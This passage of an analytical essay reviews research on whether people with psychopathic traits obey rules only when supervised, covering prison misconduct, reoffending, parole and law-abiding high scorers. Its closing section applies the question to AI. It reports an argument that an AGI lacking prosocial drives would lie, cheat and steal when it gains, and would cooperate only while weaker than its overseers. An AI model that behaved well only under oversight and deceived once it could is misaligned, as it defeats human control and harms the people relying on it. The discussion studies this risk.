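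The psychopathic men altered their accounts more than the others did. Their killings were much more instrumental according to the official evidence, but the difference disappeared in the men's own accounts. The psychopathic men altered more partly because men whose crimes really were reactive had nothing to exaggerate. Among the 22 men whose homicides were primarily instrumental, six of the eight psychopathic men and eight of the other 14 exaggerated how reactive their crimes were, a difference too small to be reliable. But within this group, higher Factor 1 scores went with greater exaggeration (*r* = .57). If the same was true of Camp and colleagues' prisoners, the interviews could have hidden a real link between Factor 1 and planned violence.

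Porter and Woodworth acknowledge that some men may have given misleading accounts without lying, because they had little insight into their motives or excused themselves without realising it. The wording of an account can also mislead. Hancock, Woodworth and Porter found that psychopathic murderers used more words such as "because" and "since" when describing their crimes, and took this as a sign that these murderers think in a primitive but rational way. It could also mean that the murderers had worked out an explanation afterwards. An assessor should give more weight to evidence from before the attack, such as messages, purchases or a journey to the scene.

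### Does planning make a person easier to deter?

A person who plans an attack has time to consider the consequences, but can also wait for a moment when the risk is low. Suppose a man would gain 100 if he robbed a shop worker at knifepoint and got away, and would lose 400 if caught. The break-even chance of being caught is 0.2. Police pass the shop so often that the chance is 0.5 on six evenings of the week, but on Sundays it is only 0.1. The weekly average is 0.44, well above break-even, yet he can still expect to gain from a robbery on a Sunday. Raising the Sunday chance above 0.2 would remove that expected gain, but extra patrols on the other six evenings would not.

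A man who attacks the same worker in a quarrel does not choose the evening. If quarrels are equally likely on any day, the police will catch him about 44% of the time, even though the risk of being caught did not restrain him. Uneven supervision can catch many reactive offenders while missing the planners. It may still prevent some planned violence, since a robber who has to wait for Sunday has fewer opportunities and may give up.

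Porter and Woodworth suggest that psychopathic killers may plan because they think a careful murder is less likely to lead to arrest, though they did not ask the men about this. If they are right, the men responded to the threat of punishment by trying to avoid capture rather than by refraining from murder. The men were in prison, so their confidence was misplaced. *The Role of Arrest Risk Perception Formation in the Association Between Psychopathy* (2021) raises the possibility that people can respond to a threat only if they perceive the risk accurately, and favours tailored responses over blanket deterrence.

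None of these studies varied the risk of punishment, so they do not directly show that instrumental offenders respond to it more than reactive ones. Samples of convicted offenders also leave out planners who were deterred or never caught.

An assessor can still look for signs that a particular person took the risk into account. A man who abandoned a robbery when a police car appeared was responding to the threat, and so was a man who waited for the car to leave. The second man's behaviour is a warning about what he may do when supervision weakens. *Moral cognition, the missing link between psychotic symptoms and acts of violence* points out, in discussing patients with schizophrenia, that instrumental violence can follow less obvious signs than an outburst does, so there may be little other warning.

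If a person's violence has been reactive, the assessor should ask how often anyone provoked them during the period of good conduct. A year without a fight means little if nobody insulted or threatened them, but is encouraging if they walked away from several quarrels. If they still lose control when provoked, a harsher penalty is unlikely to help much. Treatment may help more, and Felthous and colleagues cite evidence that some medicines can reduce impulsive aggression even in people with antisocial personality disorder.

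## Reading conduct in prison and forecasting conduct after release

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers created the threat themselves and little was at stake. People have far more to lose in prison and after release, and the two settings differ in how closely they are supervised. Guards watch prisoners, search them and control their privileges, while a parole officer may see a released man only every week or two. If men with little guilt keep rules only out of prudence, they should behave about as well as other prisoners while in custody, but much worse than others after release. PCL-R scores would then correlate weakly with rule-breaking in prison and strongly with rule-breaking after release.

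The records don't show this pattern. High scorers break more rules than other people in both places, and by about the same margin.

### Misconduct in custody

*A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct* (Leistico, Salekin and colleagues, 2007) pooled 95 studies of 15,826 people. Some covered misconduct in prisons and hospitals, and others covered offences after release. Overall, the average psychopathy score of rule-breakers was 0.55 standard deviations higher than that of other people (*d* = 0.55), so the average rule-breaker scored higher than about 71% of the people who kept the rules. For misconduct in custody alone, *d* was 0.53.

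In an earlier meta-analysis by Guy and colleagues (2005), summarised by Leistico and colleagues, the *d* among adults in institutions was 0.47 for aggressive misconduct and 0.43 for non-aggressive misconduct. Institutions usually punish an assault more heavily than a minor breach such as keeping a forbidden item, so prudent people should be especially careful to avoid assaults. There is no sign in these figures that high scorers take this extra care. But many assaults in prison are angry reactions, which the threat of punishment may do little to prevent.

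Guy and colleagues also found stronger links outside the United States than within it. So did Leistico and colleagues when they combined misconduct with reoffending, with a *d* of 0.42 in American studies, 0.63 in Canadian ones and 0.62 in European ones. This comparison can't show whether stricter American prisons deter high scorers better, because it includes offences after release and no measure of strictness. The American samples also had about twice the share of people from ethnic minorities, and the link was weaker in samples with fewer white participants. Leistico and colleagues could not tell whether country or ethnic makeup accounted for the weaker link.

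The Swiss prison that Endrass and colleagues studied comes closer to the conditions in which prudence should work. Staff locked the 113 men in single cells for about 12 hours a day, supervised them constantly while they worked in small groups, and immediately separated and reported anyone who became violent. PCL-R scores did not significantly predict physical aggression (AUC .61) but did predict threats and verbal abuse (AUC .70). Endrass and colleagues suggest that a highly controlled prison may restrain men who would be violent elsewhere.

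This would fit the prudential account, since prisoners are usually punished less for a threat than for a punch. However, the difference between the two results may be due to chance. Each extra PCL-R point multiplied the odds of physical aggression by 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09) and the odds of verbal aggression by 1.08 (1.01 to 1.16), and these intervals overlap a great deal. Few of the men had high scores, and the study did not include a prison with looser controls for comparison. Close supervision did not make the men obedient in general, either. Staff had reported 83% of them for at least one infraction, and the average was five per man.

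Endrass and colleagues describe smaller studies with mixed results. Among 50 inmates of an American prison, PCL-R scores correlated at .28 with verbal aggression and .18 with physical aggression, and only the first correlation was significant. Among 92 imprisoned sex offenders, the scores predicted both kinds of aggression.

In Schmid and colleagues' study in Mexico City, Factor 2 predicted violence as well as the total score did (AUC .74), while Factor 1 did little better than chance (.58, with a confidence interval from .45 to .71). The affective facet, which covers the lack of guilt and empathy, was the weakest predictor of the four facets. Edens, Poythress and colleagues found a similar pattern among 131 male prisoners using the Psychopathic Personality Inventory. The impulsive and antisocial half of the inventory predicted both aggressive and non-aggressive misconduct, while fearless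 dominance was essentially unrelated to either. In these studies, the men who got into trouble in prison were mainly the impulsive ones.

The Mexican study also casts doubt on how closely prisons watch people. Schmid and colleagues asked officers to fill in a form whenever a prisoner was aggressive, but these forms were the main source for only four of the 37 incidents of physical violence they counted. Another 12 came mainly from prison records and 21 from the men's own accounts. A prisoner who knows how much officers miss might reasonably expect to get away with a lot, so some misconduct in custody could still be prudent.

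Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo (2023), in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of .28 between psychopathy and dangerousness. Psychopathy therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in dangerousness, which they consider strong for a psychiatric predictor. But their measures of dangerousness included violence in institutions, reoffending, aggression in laboratories and self-reported aggression, so the combined figure can't show whether the link changes when supervision weakens.

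### Reoffending after release

The table compares links in custody with links after release. All figures are values of *d* as given by Leistico and colleagues, who also summarised Gendreau and colleagues' 2002 meta-analysis of reoffending.

| Meta-analysis and outcome | Total score | Factor 1 | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy: non-aggressive misconduct in custody | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Guy: aggressive misconduct in custody | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
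| Leistico: all misconduct in custody | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Gendreau: any reoffending | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Gendreau: violent reoffending | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Leistico: all reoffending | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

If guiltless people depend on supervision more than others do, Factor 1 should predict conduct better after release than before it. In Leistico and colleagues' figures, it is if anything a slightly worse predictor after release (0.37, compared with 0.41 before), while the figure for Factor 2 rises from 0.51 to 0.64. Neither difference was statistically significant. Schmid and colleagues describe an Argentinian study of 153 men followed for about three and a half years after release. The two facets of Factor 1 predicted reoffending barely better than chance (AUCs of .51 to .53), and the two facets of Factor 2 did slightly better (.60 to .64).

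This counts against the simplest version of the prudential account, but supervision may still make a difference. If release increased rule-breaking by the same proportion among high and low scorers, *d* could stay much the same while everyone's conduct got worse. The evidence suggests that high scorers don't depend on supervision much more than other offenders do.

Even that conclusion is uncertain, because Leistico and colleagues counted only reoffending that led to legal charges. A cold and careful man who commits fraud for years without attracting suspicion would count as not having reoffended. Factor 1 might therefore be more closely linked to actual offending after release than to recorded offending.

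### Other differences between prison and release

Supervision is only one thing that changes when a prisoner goes home. A man in a cell cannot burgle a house or drive while drunk, so his clean record may reflect a lack of opportunity. About 62% of the men in Schmid and colleagues' sample had a history of substance abuse, and someone who stayed sober in prison mainly because drugs were hard to get may not stay sober outside. These changes would make conduct worse after release even if the person had never thought about being caught.

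Other changes should improve conduct after release. Someone who leaves a violent wing has fewer people around who provoke or exploit him. Prisoners also grow older. In the Mexican sample, each additional year of age multiplied the odds of violence by 0.91, so a man ten years older than another with the same PCL-R score had about 0.39 times the odds. After a long sentence, a man may be less dangerous even though his reasons for keeping rules have not changed.

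The two records may also cover different people. If a parole board releases prisoners who behave well and keeps the others, the worst-behaved prisoners will be missing from the release figures or will enter them only when they are older.

A further problem is that the PCL-R score includes points for past offences, and people with many past offences tend to reoffend whatever their motives. Part of the PCL-R's success in predicting reoffending therefore comes from counting old crimes. Leistico and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at past crimes, but they could not take past crimes out of the score. Counting past crimes probably helps to explain why Factor 2 predicts reoffending better than Factor 1.

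Factor 1's *d* was only 0.29 in studies where raters scored the PCL-R before anyone collected the outcomes, compared with 0.45 where the raters knew the outcomes or may have known them. As in the research on planned violence, knowing what a man did may have biased the raters. A parole board has to judge in advance, so 0.29 is the more relevant figure.

*Investigating Characteristics of the Nonrecidivating Psychopathic Offender* seems at first to give better support for relying on prudence. The study covered 123 men who had scored at least 25 on the PCL-R and had attended a violence reduction programme. Courts convicted 65 of them of a new violent offence within five years of release. The other 58 were older at release and had better community support, lower Factor 2 scores and higher Factor 1 scores. Coldness combined with self-control seems to have helped these men avoid a new violent conviction.

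However, selecting men for high total scores could have produced the difference in Factor 1. A man with 18 points on Factor 2 can reach 25 with as few as three points on Factor 1, whereas a man with eight on Factor 2 needs at least 13. Men in such a sample who are low on one factor therefore tend to be high on the other. The result does show that a man with a high score can go five years without a violent conviction, but it does not show that being cold makes anyone safer.

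### Persuading a parole board

Prisoners have most to gain from behaving well, and from appearing to have changed, when they seek conditional release. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, examined the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons, including men with no sexual offences. Psychopathic men had committed more violent and non-violent offences than the others, yet they were about 2.5 times as likely to obtain conditional release. According to *Get out of jail early in Canada*, published in Maclean's, the 90 men classed as psychopaths were back in prison after about a year, compared with about two years for the others.

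The researchers had predicted that psychopathic men would win release by putting on a convincing performance at their hearings. That would be prudent but short-sighted, since the men worked for their freedom and then quickly lost it. But the researchers relied on files and did not observe the hearings, so a good prison record or a completed course, rather than charm, could have persuaded the board.

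The figure of 2.5 is also hard to interpret without the underlying release rates. If more than 40% of the other men won release, the psychopathic men could not have been 2.5 times as likely to win it, because their rate would exceed 100%. The figure would then have to be an odds ratio, which can make a difference look larger than it is. Repeat releases could also inflate it. If the researchers counted releases over a whole career, a man who won release, went back to prison and won release again would count as two successes. Some of the psychopathic men's apparent skill with parole boards may then come from their frequent returns to prison.

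A board can guard against being swayed by a prisoner's charm without settling these questions. Its members could read the file and each write down a provisional decision before the hearing. Any member who then changed their decision would have to say what new information led them to do so, and the impression that the prisoner was sincere would not be a good enough reason.

Prison staff who see someone every day may be harder to impress. Hausam, Lehmann and Dahle (2018), in *Predicting Offenders' Institutional Misconduct and Recidivism*, asked 76 officers in Berlin to rate 272 men in treatment units, whom they had known for an average of 19 months. The officers separately rated adaptive behaviour (good coping and social skills), withdrawn and dejected behaviour, and hostile, arrogant, deceitful and remorseless conduct. The adaptive ratings helped predict who would receive privileges, such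 as temporary release or a move to lower security, but the ratings of hostile and withdrawn behaviour were the ones that predicted violent offences after release.

So these units rewarded behaviour that predicted later violence less well than other behaviour did. The result needs repeating, because the researchers had release data for only 110 men, and police suspected 14 of them of a new violent offence. Still, it suggests that a board should ask officers how a man treats people who annoy him, as well as whether he is polite and takes part.

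### Good behaviour in treatment

The idea that psychopathic prisoners behave well only for show comes largely from research on treatment. In 1992, Rice, Harris and Cormier reported on a programme at a Canadian forensic hospital in which patients provided much of the therapy to one another. Psychopathic men who had been through the programme later committed violent offences at a higher rate than similar psychopathic men who had gone to prison. Many clinicians concluded that treatment makes psychopaths worse, perhaps by teaching them to read and manipulate other people. But the men were not randomly assigned to hospital or prison, and the programme was very different from modern ones.

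Endrass and colleagues also note that patients who scored above 25 on the PCL-R caused more trouble during treatment than low scorers, and that staff placed them in seclusion more often in both the first and last years. Any prudence these men had did not keep them out of trouble on the ward.

*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism* (Seto and Barbaree, 1999) reports on 283 sex offenders whose therapists had rated their behaviour in sessions, the quality of their homework, and their motivation and progress. Men who combined higher psychopathy scores with better behaviour in treatment were almost four times as likely as the other men to commit a new serious offence. Seto and Barbaree had expected men with good ratings to reoffend less. The result seemed to show that psychopathic men were faking good behaviour, and that such behaviour from a psychopathic prisoner was a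 warning sign.

*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer, using a more complete national police database, and did not reproduce the finding. Men with higher psychopathy scores still reoffended more, but behaviour in treatment no longer predicted reoffending, alone or in combination with psychopathy. When the researchers compared the two sources of data directly, the differences between the groups were smaller in the fuller records. The original records had evidently missed more offences in some groups than in others. The longer follow-up did not explain the changed result.

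Later work leaned towards the opposite result. Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found that among men scoring 25 or more on the PCL-R, those who responded worse to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner. This result was no longer significant once they left out men who had not finished the programme, so dropping out may be more informative than cooperation in treatment. A parole board therefore has no good reason to hold such cooperation against a high scorer, and only weak reason to count it in his favour.

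Current research gives more reason for hope about treatment. Rojas and Olver (2021), in *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses*, review studies in which people with strong psychopathic traits had less motivation, made smaller gains and dropped out more often. But those who stayed in well-designed programmes and made progress reoffended less. In one residential programme for 253 young sex offenders, 33% of the high scorers on psychopathy who completed treatment later reoffended violently, compared with 83% of the high scorers who did not complete it.

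A gap of 50 percentage points is too large to credit to treatment alone, since the young people who finished were different to begin with. Someone with enough self-control to complete a long programme probably also has enough to walk away from some fights. Rojas and Olver tried to account for this in their own study by measuring how much each person's risk had changed during treatment. Among about 100 young people followed for 11 years, those who improved more tended to reoffend less after adjusting for psychopathy and initial risk, but the result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

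Changes in what prisoners say about crime may also help predict whether they reoffend. In *Therapeutic and risk relevance of psychopathy and general criminal attitude change*, 212 men in a prison programme for sex offenders filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to the law. Those whose answers improved, especially on whether breaking the law can be excused, reoffended less over an average of almost 13 years. Men hoping for release had a strong reason to fake such answers, and some probably did, but apparently not so many that the answers became useless for prediction.

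Even successful treatment may not give a person a conscience. A programme that teaches someone to stop and think about the consequences makes him more prudent, which benefits potential victims. But his good conduct would still depend on his expecting to face consequences.

### Testing supervision after release

None of these studies varied the level of supervision alone. A good trial would randomly assign released people to closer or lighter supervision and compare the effect on those with high and low Factor 1 scores. If people who don't feel guilt depend more on supervision, its level should make a larger difference among high scorers.

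The researchers would need to look beyond official records, because closer supervision also uncovers a larger share of breaches. Suppose 100 people under light supervision commit 50 breaches of their conditions, and officers discover 30% of them. A similar group under closer supervision commits only 25, but officers discover 80% of them. The official count is 20 instead of 15, so closer supervision appears to have failed although it halved the number of breaches. Confidential interviews or random drug tests, done the same way in both groups, would give a fairer comparison.

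The same problem affects any comparison between prison and release. If guards notice most of what happens on a wing and police solve few burglaries, a man's official record could improve after release while his behaviour gets worse.

### A worked forecast

A parole board has to decide about one person, often with the help of a risk score. Suppose a prison service releases 1,000 people, 300 of whom will reoffend. A test flags 60% of those who will reoffend (its sensitivity) and leaves 70% of those who won't unflagged (its specificity).

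| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 210 | 390 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 390 people the test flags, 180 reoffend, or about 46%. This is well above the average of 30%, but a board that refused release to everyone flagged would keep 210 people in prison who would not have reoffended. It would also release 120 people who would reoffend, about one in five of those the test does not flag.

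The imaginary test is better than the PCL-R usually is. With a *d* of 0.50 and the same specificity, a test would flag only about 49% of reoffenders (assuming scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups). It would flag 357 people, of whom 147 (41%) would reoffend.

Forecasts are harder still when the offence is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 people will commit a violent offence, the original test flags 60 of them and 270 others. Only 18% of those flagged will commit one, although the test is as accurate as before. A board that hears "high risk" should therefore ask how many people with that score reoffended, over what period and with what kind of offence.

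Risk scores may be least useful for the prisoners who most worry parole boards. Queen Mary University of London's *Predicting violence among psychopaths is no more than chance* reports that risk tools failed to predict which psychopathic prisoners would be violent after release. Jeremy Coid, one of the researchers, suggested that these men are too similar in age and criminal history for the tools to separate them. The study did not include prisoners serving life sentences, so the result may not apply to them.

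A clean prison record lowers the estimated risk of reoffending less than it might seem to. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend after release, and that 75% of those 300 kept all the rules in their last year inside, compared with 90% of the other 700. Of the 855 people with clean records, 225 will reoffend, so a clean record lowers the risk only from 30% to 26%. Among the 145 people who broke a rule, the risk is 52%. The more people behave well under close watch, whatever their reasons, the less a board can learn from one person's good behaviour.

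Conduct under lighter supervision should be more informative. Suppose all 1,000 people first spend some months on day release, working outside the prison with occasional checks, and only half of the eventual reoffenders keep the rules, compared with 80% of the others. Someone who keeps the rules then has a 21% risk of reoffending. But a prisoner who knows that full release depends on these months has an unusually strong reason to behave. The board could therefore also reduce checks gradually after full release, without announcing when they will end, and restore them quickly if the person breaks a condition.

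## Explaining why many people with high psychopathic traits keep the law

To find out whether the threat of punishment ever deters people with strong psychopathic traits, researchers have to study those without convictions, not only prisoners.

Psychologists often call such people "successful psychopaths", but *A systematic review on the current conceptualisations of successful psychopathy* (Wallace, Fido and colleagues, 2022) found no unified definition of the term. Some researchers take success to mean fame and fortune, while others mean only the absence of prominent antisocial behaviour, according to PsyPost's *Is the successful psychopath a myth or reality*. A rich fraudster whom nobody has caught would meet the first definition but not the second. An assessor needs to know whether the person keeps rules, which neither wealth nor a clean record can establish.

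### Recruiting people outside prison

In the 1970s, Widom placed an advertisement describing psychopathic characteristics in a Boston counterculture newspaper. Twenty-three men and five women replied. Widom (1977) reports in *Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths* that many had been arrested often but rarely convicted. Later researchers advertised for a "personality study" and gave 54 people the PCL-R. Roughly 40% reported no contact with the criminal justice system, yet a sizeable share of that group described a substantial history of violence.

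Other researchers have recruited through workplaces and temporary-employment agencies, usually in small numbers. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025) recruited a much larger group through a charity's website for *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*. The site offered visitors the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure and invited American adults who scored in the top 5% for their gender to take part in research. The final sample had 288 high scorers and a comparison group of 427. The table shows what they reported about their own lives.

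| | High scorers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Committed any listed crime | 86% | 42% |
| Charged with any | 38% | 20% |
| Convicted of any | 32% | 17% |
| Committed theft | 53% | 12% |
| Convicted of theft | 6% | 3% |
| Committed assault | 42% | 6% |
| Convicted of assault | 7% | 2% |

Only 14% of the high scorers said they had committed none of the crimes listed. About two-thirds had no conviction, but at least 156 of those 196 people (80%) admitted a crime, compared with at least 30% of the unconvicted people in the comparison group. The list included minor offences such as truancy and drug possession, so some of the 156 may have done nothing very serious.

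These figures may exaggerate the problem, because people who look up psychopathy online may have had more trouble in the past than others with the same traits. Some answers also look careless, because five people in the comparison group reported a conviction for rape but only four reported a charge.

High scorers on psychopathic traits who admitted theft were about half as likely as other admitted thieves to have a conviction for it, but they were also almost nine years younger on average, so they had had less time to be caught. *Psychopathic personality traits and the successful criminal* (Boccio and Beaver, 2018) found that people with high levels of these traits commit more crimes, report more arrests and appear no better at avoiding arrest for the crimes they commit. They may still avoid conviction without any such advantage. If each theft has a 5% chance of leading to a conviction, someone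 who steals ten times has about a 60% chance of never being convicted.

### Six explanations and what they predict

Undetected offending therefore explains many clean records, but probably not all. The table lists six explanations, and several could apply to the same person.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Keeping the law pays | The person breaks rules when detection becomes unlikely or the sanction lighter |
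| Better impulse control | The person has few outbursts and commits few badly planned offences, but may still commit planned ones |
| A milder form | The person has weaker traits than convicted people and responds to supervision much as most people do |
| Legitimate routes | The person may start offending after losing a job or income, even if supervision stays the same |
| Undetected offending | Confidential interviews reveal crimes that are missing from the official record |
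| Some concern for others | The person spares certain people even when harming them would be safe and profitable |

Legitimate opportunities keep people law-abiding partly through prudence, since in Becker's model people compare crime with other uses of their time. Suppose a fraud brings 100 if it succeeds and costs 400 if detected. A prudent person with no other use for the time commits it if the chance of detection is below 0.2. If they could earn 80 honestly in the same hours, the chance would have to be below 0.04. At a chance of 0.1, this person stays honest while the work is available and commits the fraud once it ends, even though supervision hasn't changed.

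The idea of a milder form of psychopathy is difficult to test with the PCL-R because three of its items depend on a person's record of offending. Two people with the same personality could differ by up to six points if the police caught only one of them. Nero and colleagues interviewed 44 of their high scorers with a shorter version of the checklist, scored from 0 to 24. The average was 14, below the usual clinical cut-off of 18. Many of these people probably had milder traits than a prisoner who scores 30 on the full PCL-R, but part of the gap may come from how the checklist counts crime.

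### Stress and adapting to new rules

In *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*, Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) compared the bodily reactions of 16 psychopathic men with convictions, 13 psychopathic men without convictions and 26 controls during a task designed to provoke emotion. The convicted men showed a weaker cardiovascular response than the controls, much as Lykken's account of low anxiety would suggest, but the unconvicted men showed a stronger response than the controls.

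The unconvicted men also did better than both other groups on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by a rule such as colour or shape and has to work out from feedback when the rule has changed. Someone who reacts strongly to danger and adapts quickly to new conditions seems well equipped to act prudently.

However, the paper's title describes both groups as criminal psychopaths. They differed in whether they had been convicted, so the unconvicted men may have used these abilities to avoid capture rather than crime. Thirteen men is also a very small group. And a strong stress response can't be essential for staying out of trouble, because in *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates*, young people with lasting callous traits but few conduct problems scored low on anxiety. They also scored low on reactive aggression,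 which fits better with the idea that good self-regulation protects them.

### Learning to control impulses

The best-known evidence for self-control as an explanation comes from Lasko and Chester (2021), whose research Young (2020) describes in *"Successful" psychopaths learn to control their antisocial impulses*. Lasko and Chester used seven years of data on 1,354 American adolescents who had committed serious offences and who regularly answered questions about their psychopathic traits, their control over impulses and aggression, and any new offences. Lasko and Chester defined "successful" as not reoffending.

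Young offenders who began with more grandiose and manipulative traits improved faster in impulse control and the suppression of aggression. The effect was notably larger among those who did not reoffend. The pattern held when Lasko and Chester tried other cut-offs for the number of new offences and when they also counted school enrolment as success. They think growing self-control compensates for these young people's antisocial tendencies.

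Part of the result may have a more mundane explanation, which is that people who start with poor self-control have more room to improve. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study suggests greater impulse control separates successful from unsuccessful psychopaths* (2021) reports that, according to Lasko and Chester, successful psychopathic people may gain control faster than their more prosocial peers but still end up with less of it. Most adolescents also become more restrained as they grow up. The US Office of Juvenile Justice and Delinquency Prevention reports from the same research project that offenders who stopped by their early twenties were more mature than those who continued to 25. Staying out of trouble could also make life calmer and self-control easier.

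Even if Lasko and Chester are right that self-control leads some people with high psychopathic traits to keep the law, we still don't know their motive for using it. Self-control can help a prudent person wait for a better reward or help someone with a conscience follow it. A young offender who has learned to count to ten before acting might hold back because he fears prison or because he doesn't want to hurt the other boy.

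In an earlier study, from 2010, researchers asked American psychologists, criminal attorneys and professors whether they had known a successful person who fitted Hare's description of a psychopath, and if so, to rate that person. They rated these people as more conscientious than the typical psychopath. But a rater who knows that someone has done well may assume that the person is disciplined. Self-control may also leave much unexplained, since *Dark Triad Psychopathy Outperforms Self-Control in Predicting Antisocial Outcomes* (2022) reports that psychopathy predicted those outcomes better than self-control did. That comparison somewhat understates the role of self-control, because psychopathy questionnaires usually measure impulsiveness too.

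### Money, parents and ambition

In *Do early environmental factors influence the relationship between psychopathy and crime*, Veltman, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) followed 1,200 young adults in Amsterdam and adjusted for earlier delinquency. Among the outside influences they studied, family status, measured by the parents' education, was the most reliable protection. Dolan (2025) explains in *Some with psychopathic traits stay out of trouble* that callous or egocentric people were more likely to commit crimes later if they came from lower-status families, and less likely if they came from higher-status ones.

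We would expect this if well-off people can get what they want legally. They also have more to lose from a conviction, and the police may pay them less attention. The researchers used self-reports as well as official records, which reduces any bias from uneven policing.

Parental monitoring also weakened the link between total psychopathy scores and crime, though the researchers call this support preliminary. The effect may reflect prudence, because parents who know where their children are can detect more. But the measure also covered parents who encouraged open communication, and a young person who talks to their parents may care what they think. The participants were also describing their upbringing in retrospect, at 18 to 21. Findings on parental absence conflict. In Amsterdam, egocentric people were more likely to offend if a parent had been absent, whereas Ishikawa and colleagues' unconvicted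 men had experienced more parental absence than the convicted ones. Perhaps Ishikawa's small American sample was unusual.

In *Successful Psychopathy Predicts Variation in Ambition and Motivations for Life Success*, Wallace, Cunningham and Fido (2026) asked 224 British adults, most of them women, what they wanted from life. People who scored higher on a successful psychopathy questionnaire were more ambitious (*r* = .38) and cared more about status and wealth (*r* = .33). Scores had no significant link with how much people valued family or contributing to society. Such ambition could keep someone within the law while their career is going well.

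The link with wealth is partly built in, however, because the questionnaire includes the statement "I am motivated by financial gains". The researchers also did not ask about crime. In earlier work, scores on the questionnaire rose with boldness and meanness but not disinhibition, so high scorers are rather like Vera, the bold employee who left the till alone only while it was closely checked.

### Some concern for others

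A person with strong psychopathic traits might also keep some rules out of concern for others, as other people do. Green, in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong*, describes a review of 66 studies with 5,711 people in which 89% of tests did not show less empathy in people with higher psychopathy scores. This doesn't prove that their empathy was normal, because small studies can miss real differences and many of the tests asked people to recognise emotions in faces or voices, which a person can do without caring. In Radecki and colleagues' much larger sample, prisoners with higher Factor 1 scores did report less concern for others.

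Nero and colleagues measured concern by asking how much people would give up for others. Participants named seven people they knew, ranging from the closest person in their life to a near stranger. For each one, they chose between keeping an imaginary sum of $75 to $155 and splitting $150 equally. High scorers' generosity fell more steeply with social distance, and of the three triarchic traits, only meanness predicted this. The difference between the groups was large (*d* = 0.91), but if their results follow similar bell curves, about 18% of the high scorers still valued others more than the average person in the comparison group.

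Among the high scorers, those who placed less value on other people reported more antisocial behaviour, so some of them may behave better because they care a little more. The effect seems small. The value placed on others accounted for only about 4% of the difference in antisocial behaviour between the groups, and for no significant share when the researchers used psychopathy scores across the whole sample instead of comparing groups. Generosity to a close friend can also be an investment, and people with callous traits seem to withhold cooperation mainly from partners who are of little value to them.

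### Adaptive does not mean prudent

Some evolutionary researchers argue that psychopathic traits persist because they help the people who have them leave more surviving descendants. In one version of the theory, exploiting others works while exploiters are rare but fails when they mostly meet one another. Similarly, Balbuena and colleagues found that high-scoring students earned more against low scorers than against other high scorers.

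Psychopathic traits have drawbacks as well as benefits. Ene, Wong and Salali (2022) conclude in *Is it good to be bad?* that the traits may involve trade-offs between fertility and mortality, and between the number of children and how well those children fare. Boccio and Beaver found that people with these traits were more likely to become victims of crime, and PsyPost's *Youth with psychopathic traits at increased risk of dying young* reports a higher risk of early death. Ene and colleagues also doubt that psychopaths are a separate type with a fixed cheating strategy, partly because the traits depend on upbringing as well as genes.

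An evolutionary account of psychopathic traits does little to explain why a particular person obeys the law. A reckless man who has many children and dies at 35 could be well adapted in the evolutionary sense and still be imprudent.

### How much of this is evidence of prudence?

There is little evidence that prudence is what keeps many people with high psychopathic traits within the law. The community studies show that some people with strong traits avoid conviction, and that self-control and a comfortable background may help. Prudence would explain these results, but so would several other explanations. None of the studies tracked law-abiding people with high scores as their chance of being caught changed, and none established why they had passed up a particular crime. Veltman (2024) says in *Elucidating Successful Manifestations of Psychopathy* that research directly testing the main theories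 remains limited.

The experiments with coin flips and divided money are better evidence, though the sums were trivial and most participants had only moderate scores. A more useful study would recruit people like Nero and colleagues' high scorers, ask them in confidence about real opportunities they had turned down, and interview them again after a probation order ended or a promotion freed them from close supervision. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to guess that some of these people behave because it benefits them, but this remains unproven for the group as a whole.

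### What an assessor should ask

These questions can help to separate the explanations in an individual case:

- What has the person done that never reached an official record? Former colleagues, partners and neighbours may give a franker answer than the person does.
- When could they have gained a lot by breaking a rule, with almost no risk, and what did they do? If they can describe only occasions when they would probably have been caught, their restraint may depend on supervision.
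- How did they behave when they lost a job, ran out of money or missed a promotion? Someone who stayed honest through a bad year does not depend entirely on legitimate success.
- Do they keep their temper when they are tired, drunk or insulted? If they do, impulse control probably explains part of their record, though it leaves open what they would do with time to plan.
- Whom do they treat well who can do nothing for them in return? Years of unobserved care for a sick relative with no money would be hard to explain by prudence alone.
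- How much of a low psychopathy score comes from the lack of a criminal record? If much of it does, the person may not have milder traits at all.

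## Judging whether an AGI without prosocial drives would cooperate only while weaker

The evidence so far has come from people. Even the coldest of them can lose a job or go to prison, and many seem to care a little about somebody. A brain-like AGI might care about nobody if its programmers left out prosocial drives. Steven Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) that we will get such an AI unless someone invents a way to prevent it. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that would lie, cheat and steal whenever it gained from it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

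An AGI without prosocial drives would also keep its promises whenever doing so served its goals better than breaking them. If Byrnes is right about its motives, its conduct would depend on what its overseers could do to it, and therefore on how powerful it was compared with them.

### From impressive feats to "bad to get caught lying"

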